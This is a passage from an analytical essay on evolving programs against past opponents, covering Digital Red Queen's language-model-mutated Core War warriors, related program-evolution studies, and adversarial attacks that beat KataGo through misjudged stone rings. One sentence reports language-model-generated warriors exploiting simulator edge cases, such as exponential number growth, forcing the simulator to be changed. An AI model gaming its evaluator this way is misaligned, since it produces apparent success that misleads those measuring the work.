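AlphaStar's league grew to almost 900 past players, but a search may need far fewer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mutate programs that compete in a game called Core War. They varied the number of earlier champions each new program had to face, from one to ten, then tested the evolved programs against hundreds written by people.

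### A fight inside one memory

In Core War, a game that dates from 1984, players write short programs called warriors in a simple language, Redcode. A simulator places the warriors at random in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction. A warrior can run several processes, or threads, and loses when all of them have stopped. The instruction DAT stops any process that executes it, so a warrior attacks by writing DATs into cells that its opponents' processes are about to execute.

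The memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents, copy itself or rewrite its own instructions. Bombers scatter DAT instructions through the memory, replicators copy themselves to many places, and scanners look for opponents before attacking. A small change to a warrior can completely change the result of a battle.

Crashing an opponent's program is the aim in Core War, though it was a loophole in the five-in-a-row tournament. Some warriors generated by language models still exploited edge cases in the simulator, for example by making numbers grow exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues had to modify the simulator to handle them.

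### Credit for staying alive

In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally:

fitness of warrior i = sum, over the steps at which i is alive, of (N / T) × (1 / number of warriors alive)

A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps, and a warrior's fitness is its average score over 20 battles with different starting positions. If one of two warriors destroys the other a quarter of the way through, each has earned 0.25 points by then, and the winner collects the remaining 1.5, for a total of 1.75. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark that includes Core War, also treats a battle that both survive as a draw.

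In a battle of more than two warriors, a warrior can gain from another warrior's attack. If one of three warriors destroys another halfway through and the third survives, the attacker and the bystander each get 1.25 points, and the victim gets 0.5. Fitness in such a battle is therefore only a rough guide to whether a warrior could beat each opponent one-on-one.

### One champion per round, one warrior per niche

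A run starts with a single warrior. The first round evolves a second warrior to fight it, the next round evolves a third to fight the first two, and so on. The best warrior of each round becomes a champion and never changes again. Each round is therefore an ordinary evolutionary search whose fitness function stays fixed until the new champion joins the opponents. Some runs keep only the last K champions as opponents, where K is the history length.

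The champions form a kind of hall of fame, but they all fight in the same battle. Sakana AI, which worked on the project with MIT, presents the method in its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, as a minimal version of earlier self-play methods. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) instead uses a language model within policy-space response oracles, so each new program has to do well against a calculated mixture of earlier ones.

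Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each type. A warrior's type depends on how many threads it starts and how much of the memory it uses. These two numbers assign it to a cell in a grid, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a warrior at random from the grid.
2. Ask the language model to modify it.
3. Run the new warrior in battle to measure its fitness and its type.
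4. Store it if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the warrior already there.

With MAP-Elites, a weak but unusual warrior can survive in its own cell and later lead to a strong one. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare this to keeping ants out of races with cheetahs, since selecting only for speed would leave no ants. When Kumar and colleagues put every warrior in the same cell, the search reached lower fitness, especially in later rounds. They measured fitness against the round's own opponents, so the comparison does not show whether MAP-Elites also helps against unfamiliar ones.

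The grid works only if its scores are comparable. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that a candidate can look strong because it met an easy opponent. Digital Red Queen avoids this problem within a round because every warrior meets the same champions. Opponents differ between rounds, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging 1,920 grids from their runs was not strictly justified. Broadly, warriors with many threads did best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every thread.

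### Specialists for 294 opponents

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. They used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average.

After 1,000 iterations per opponent, 283 of the 294 human warriors (96.3%) had lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors.

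This is overspecialisation to a fixed proxy. Each warrior's fitness came from battles with one opponent whose program never changed. If that opponent was a bomber, for example, there was no selection pressure for a defence against scanners. Training and test battles used the same rules, so the weakness comes from the gap between training and test opponents.

The two percentages don't measure that gap, however. If 294 warriors each beat or tie about 28% of the opponents, nearly every opponent is likely to be beaten or tied by at least one of them, even if no warrior is specially adapted to the opponent it evolved against. The 96.3% is only an upper limit on how often the warriors beat or tied the opponents they had evolved against.

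The fixed opponents also did not make the warriors worse overall. The rise from 1.7% to 27.9% is too large to come from counting ties alone, and much of what helps against one opponent, such as running without errors and staying alive, helps against others too. The two figures cover only the start and end of the search, so they can't show whether performance against other opponents peaked earlier and then fell.

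### Ten predecessors or only one

For the longer runs, Kumar and colleagues used 96 human-written warriors as starting points and compared history lengths from 1 to 10. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied one-on-one. Generality played no part in selection, so it can measure objective fitness.

Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion. One warrior, which Kumar and colleagues chose as a strong example, beat 80% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied nearly 85%.

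This result is evidence against a general expectation that a population will drift unless it keeps facing past opponents. A moving proxy can therefore narrow the opponent gap even if the search tests only one opponent at a time.

Even the runs with the shortest history kept the earlier champions, which were all placed in the grid at the start of every round. An old skill could therefore return whenever it was useful against the latest champion. The runs were also fairly short, since the 1,920 grids amount to 20 rounds for each starting warrior, and the robots in early competitive experiments made real progress at first too.

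A longer history had a clearer effect on loops. Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer intransitive loops of three champions with a history of ten than with a history of one. Every such loop contains an older champion that beats a newer one, so fewer loops suggest less forgetting. The method almost guarantees some of this reduction, because a warrior with a longer history has to do well against more of the champions in the count.

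When programs evolved against only their latest predecessor, generality rose despite the many loops, much as quality did in the intransitive number game. Counting loops is therefore a poor substitute for testing against outside opponents.

A longer history also changes the number of warriors in each battle. Warriors with a history of one evolve in duels, like those in the generality test, while those with a history of ten evolve in battles of up to eleven, where a warrior can benefit when others attack each other. A longer history may help warriors keep their ability to beat old opponents while making their training less like the test.

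### Similar behaviour from different code

Kumar and colleagues also recorded each champion's fitness against all 317 human warriors and found that these results varied less between independent runs as the rounds went on, although the champions' source code did not converge. They compare this to the way mammals and insects evolved eyes independently.

The convergence is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, not in every run, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. It may also come partly from the warriors' strength, since two warriors that beat almost every opponent must have similar results. All the runs also used the same language model, whose biases could have pushed them in the same direction.

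### How far the human warriors can be trusted

The 317 human warriors come from two public collections. They sample what people have tried rather than everything a Redcode program could do, and nobody wrote them to beat these champions. High generality is good evidence against overspecialisation to the run's own champions, but it does not rule out a weakness that a new opponent could exploit.

Some of the 96 starting warriors may also be among the 317 test warriors. This would matter little, because each run starts from only one warrior, which can change the run's generality by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Human-written test warriors similar to the starting warrior are a bigger concern, since a defence against the starting warrior may also work against many of them.

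Generality takes a lot of computation to measure, because it requires battles against every human warrior. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict it from a warrior's source code. The model explained about 46% of the variation in generality on test data (a correlation of roughly 0.68). They suggest using such predictions to filter out weak warriors or even replace battles during the search.

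Using the model's predictions to select warriors would turn an independent test into a proxy. A rough prediction could save time by removing obviously poor warriors. But if predictions replaced battles altogether, selection would favour warriors whose code the model overrates, and there would be no battle results to correct those errors.

### Other games and newer models

*Foundation Model Self-Play* gives mixed evidence on the value of an archive. Dharna and colleagues had a language model write programs for Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer with a limited turning radius chases a slower but more agile evader. In the basic version, the model rewrites a single program for each side based on its score against the current opponent. Another version keeps an archive for each side. A new program joins the archive if it differs enough from those already there. Otherwise, it replaces the most similar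 one only if it performs better.

After the runs, Dharna and colleagues tested the programs against a shared pool of opponents from all the methods and some human-designed ones. The archive version had the best combination of quality and variety. But the basic version found the highest-rated evader, and the differences between the methods' champions were not statistically significant.

Even a version that received no scores produced good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the language model had already learned suitable strategies in training. This is less likely to explain the Core War results, because the model's first attempts beat so few human-written warriors. A second game used seven fixed defences. The archives contained programs that beat six of them, but none that beat the seventh, which combined several of the others.

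Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, reused the Digital Red Queen code with newer language models. They compared one model working alone with four copies of it and with a group of four different models, keeping the total number of calls to the models about the same. In the groups, each model sent its champions to the others. The table gives the highest generality reached in a run, averaged over runs, with standard deviations where available:

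| Model | Alone | With three copies of itself | With three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% ± 3.5 | 82.5% ± 10.6 | 85.0% ± 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% ± 0.0 | 72.5% ± 2.9 | 76.7% ± 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% ± 0.0 | 76.7% ± 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% ± 14.1 | 53.8% ± 6.3 | 70.0% ± 5.0 |

The mixed group did best for all four models, but many of the ranges overlap, and Donaghy and Rastogi do not state the number of runs or the size of the test set. Using each run's best round against the test opponents can also inflate scores through luck. Champions from other models could enter both the grid and the list of opponents, so a weaker model could improve by modifying a stronger model's warrior. Donaghy and Rastogi did not vary the history length, so they did not test whether one predecessor is enough.

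The mixed group's combined grid had a reported total fitness of 45.90, compared with 20.46 for a model working alone. But the fitness formula distributes N points in a battle of N warriors, so a larger battle can produce higher scores without better warriors. The totals are comparable only if both grids faced the same opponents.

Evolved programs also did worse against unfamiliar opponents in a very different game. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for a capture-the-flag contest between teams of three simulated boats. Programs from ShinkaEvolve, a system that used a fixed set of opponents, won 78.0% of games against those opponents but only 34.2% against five unfamiliar ones. Because a training score would not reveal such a drop, *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders of software against each other, measures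 progress against an outside attacker and past opponents.

Li and colleagues' own system adds each new champion to its set of opponents. It won 61.7% of games against the unfamiliar opponents, and its overall win rate implies about 74% against the familiar ones. It therefore gained much more against unfamiliar opponents than it lost against familiar ones.

The system also doubled the weight of the opponent the champion did worst against, and it confirmed promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three. In preliminary tests, scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so the three-game scores mostly reflected luck. Each main result comes from three runs, but Li and colleagues tested removing each change in only one run. Their system also used more computation than its rivals because of the extra games, so it is unclear how much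 of the improvement came from keeping past champions.

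## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

An opponent gap can persist in a program far stronger than any person. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by self-play reinforcement learning, not by an evolutionary algorithm. But its results, like subjective fitness, come from games against opponents that change as it improves, in this case copies of itself, so its success may not carry over to other opponents. In 2022, researchers found a way of playing that beat KataGo in most games but lost to amateurs.

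### What self-play teaches

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

For any position, KataGo's network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. Search is measured in visits, each of which is one pass through the tree of continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play trains the network to suggest the moves that the search favored and to predict who won.

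When a Go network trains against a copy of itself, each side wins about half the games, whether the network is good or bad. The network learns from which positions led to wins, so it learns little about positions that its own games rarely reach. One example is a large ring, a group of stones that loops around and joins up with itself. In a 2023 thread, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator David Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to teach the network about them. A copy with the same blind spot may also fail to attack the ring, and then the game's result will not reveal the mistake.

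Wu suspected that the network had learned a faulty way of counting liberties. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can go around and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might seem to have twelve, and so look safe when it is close to capture.

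Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad outline of this explanation. In many positions that the network misjudged, the error disappeared when he edited the stones to break the ring. Like the shortcut of using long blocks to guess the answer in the majority problem, the faulty count works in most training cases.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning, because an untrained attacker would have lost every game against the latest version.

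The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, the attacker's scattered stones kept a large area from counting as KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. The exploit therefore relied partly on the difference between these rules and human practice, and partly on the lack of similar opponents in KataGo's training. However, KataGo had trained under the same rules and could have avoided the loss by playing on.

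Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a new attacker. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The new attacker also beat the version of KataGo without the passing restriction. It used 600 visits per move throughout:

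| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The attacker's last two win rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. Its true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but it is an impractical defence because a single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

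Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues looked for such a loop because it distinguishes a specific exploit from generally better play. They also point out that the loop conflicts with the spinning-top picture of games, which suggests that a very strong player should rarely be part of one.

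People could use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Without further training, the attacker used the same ring exploit to win 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. These rates are low, but the team estimates that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the best 250 in the world.

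### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

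Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. For each defence, they trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defence | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
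| Training on known attacks, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers, their training budgets and the amounts of search differ. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that one attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none made it safe from a new attacker.

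**Training on known attacks.** The gift attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained that similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where the gift is usually harmless. The rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the developer changed the rule. The mistake involves only two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

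In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. One reader of the 2023 thread had suggested that such training could cycle, with KataGo learning to avoid rings in one corner of the board, then forgetting this while learning to avoid them in the next.

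With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo usually beat both the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which still included games from every previous round. Like an archive, these games prevented forgetting, but KataGo did not learn from them to handle new kinds of rings. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 visits. The attacker's training used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo's. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, however, so the defence did help against that attacker.

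A failed attack is also only weak evidence of a good defence. Three of the attackers did fairly badly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat those versions too, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It had no training on known attacks, and a new ring attacker beat it in 78% of games even when the transformer used twice as many visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation for the weakness, although the shortage of rings in self-play still could be. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that chooses moves the same way gives a program little incentive to explore.

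Defending against any one attack took little computation. Finding attacks to train on took far more, 18 times as much as the defence in the repeated rounds. The KataGo developer pointed out that rings vary in size, number of liberties and what they enclose, among other things, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Each attacker finds one or two that work, and its training doesn't reward finding others, so a designer could run many rounds and still miss most of the combinations that work.

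Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, or using methods that might discover them during ordinary training. Such methods include policy-space response oracles and the one behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. AlphaStar kept some weaknesses despite its exploiters, so adding exploiters would not guarantee a robust Go program.

### Newer networks, old attacks

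Later work has improved the networks but has not settled whether they are robust. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They tested the result on 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' attacker. They estimated that the attack had a 70% chance of success against a purely convolutional network and a 24% chance against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from the same collection of human games, so the difference probably comes from the design. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that fixed attacks are easier to defend against.

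KataGo's website announced in August 2026 that its self-play was switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. The site's updates up to 15 September 2026 report no tests with newly trained attackers. The new networks may be more robust, especially since KataGo's training has included ring positions for years, but their greater strength in ordinary games is not evidence of that. The site also warns that its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

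The exploit is still well known among Go players. Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). This sounds like the ring attack, but the report doesn't identify the version of any program he meant, so it is weak evidence about the latest networks. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the known flaws of programs trained this way.

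The best published evidence on KataGo's main series of networks is therefore still the test of the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of its games to a new attacker despite using a large amount of search. It is not known whether a new attacker could do the same to the 2026 networks.

### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Calling this Goodhart's law assumes that the designer wants a program that no opponent can reliably beat, and uses self-play results as a proxy for that. There was some reason to trust this proxy, because idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But KataGo kept getting better at beating its earlier versions and still lost almost every game to a player that amateurs could beat, so its self-play results no longer tracked its strength against all opponents.

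The case against assumes that the designer wants the best average result against the people and programs KataGo is likely to meet. By that standard, self-play worked very well. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he had said people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin won the match 2–1, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as unsure he could do so consistently. Three games are a small sample, but the best human player needed a head start, which fits the view that KataGo is stronger than people in normal play.

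On this second view, nobody had optimised KataGo for the worst case, so its failure there does not show that a proxy had diverged from its goal. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that they were more willing than KataGo's developer to give up some average strength for robustness. They also note that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between the two. However, a program with limited training still has to divide its games between common and rare positions.

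The argument over the word "superhuman" in the 2023 thread has the same basis. The original post claimed that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong amateurs could beat the best of them. A critic replied that people were using a strategy that another program had found with a lot of computation. The original poster compared this to a chess player who prepares for a match with a computer and still gets the credit for winning. KataGo was superhuman if the word means being able to beat people who play normally, but not if it means being able to beat everyone, including opponents who have studied the program.

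Even if the goal is good worst-case play, it is hard to call this Goodhart's law. If selection made self-play results less reliable, then at some earlier stage better results should have meant a better worst case. Wang and colleagues' tests on older networks don't show this. The attacker that beat the latest KataGo did badly against a much earlier version, but an attacker from early in its own training, when it was learning to beat that earlier version, did badly against the later ones. The first result therefore doesn't establish that KataGo became easier to exploit. Each version seems to have had its own weaknesses, and the worst case may have been poor all along, in which case self-play left the opponent gap open but did not widen it. A better test would train new attackers against versions from every stage, with the same amount of computation for each.

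Goodhart's law applies more clearly within a single game. KataGo chooses moves largely by its estimate of its chance of winning, a proxy for the real chance. The estimate is excellent in ordinary positions but badly wrong in some positions with large rings of stones. This is extremal Goodhart, because KataGo relies on the estimate outside the range where it works.

It is also adversarial Goodhart, since the attacker creates those positions on purpose. The attacker fits Manheim and Garrabrant's description better than the evolved opponents did, because it could query the network whose estimates it was exploiting. The extremal form explains why KataGo misjudges a ring, while the adversarial form explains how a mistake that matters in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games could decide nearly all of the attacker's games. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of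 nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.
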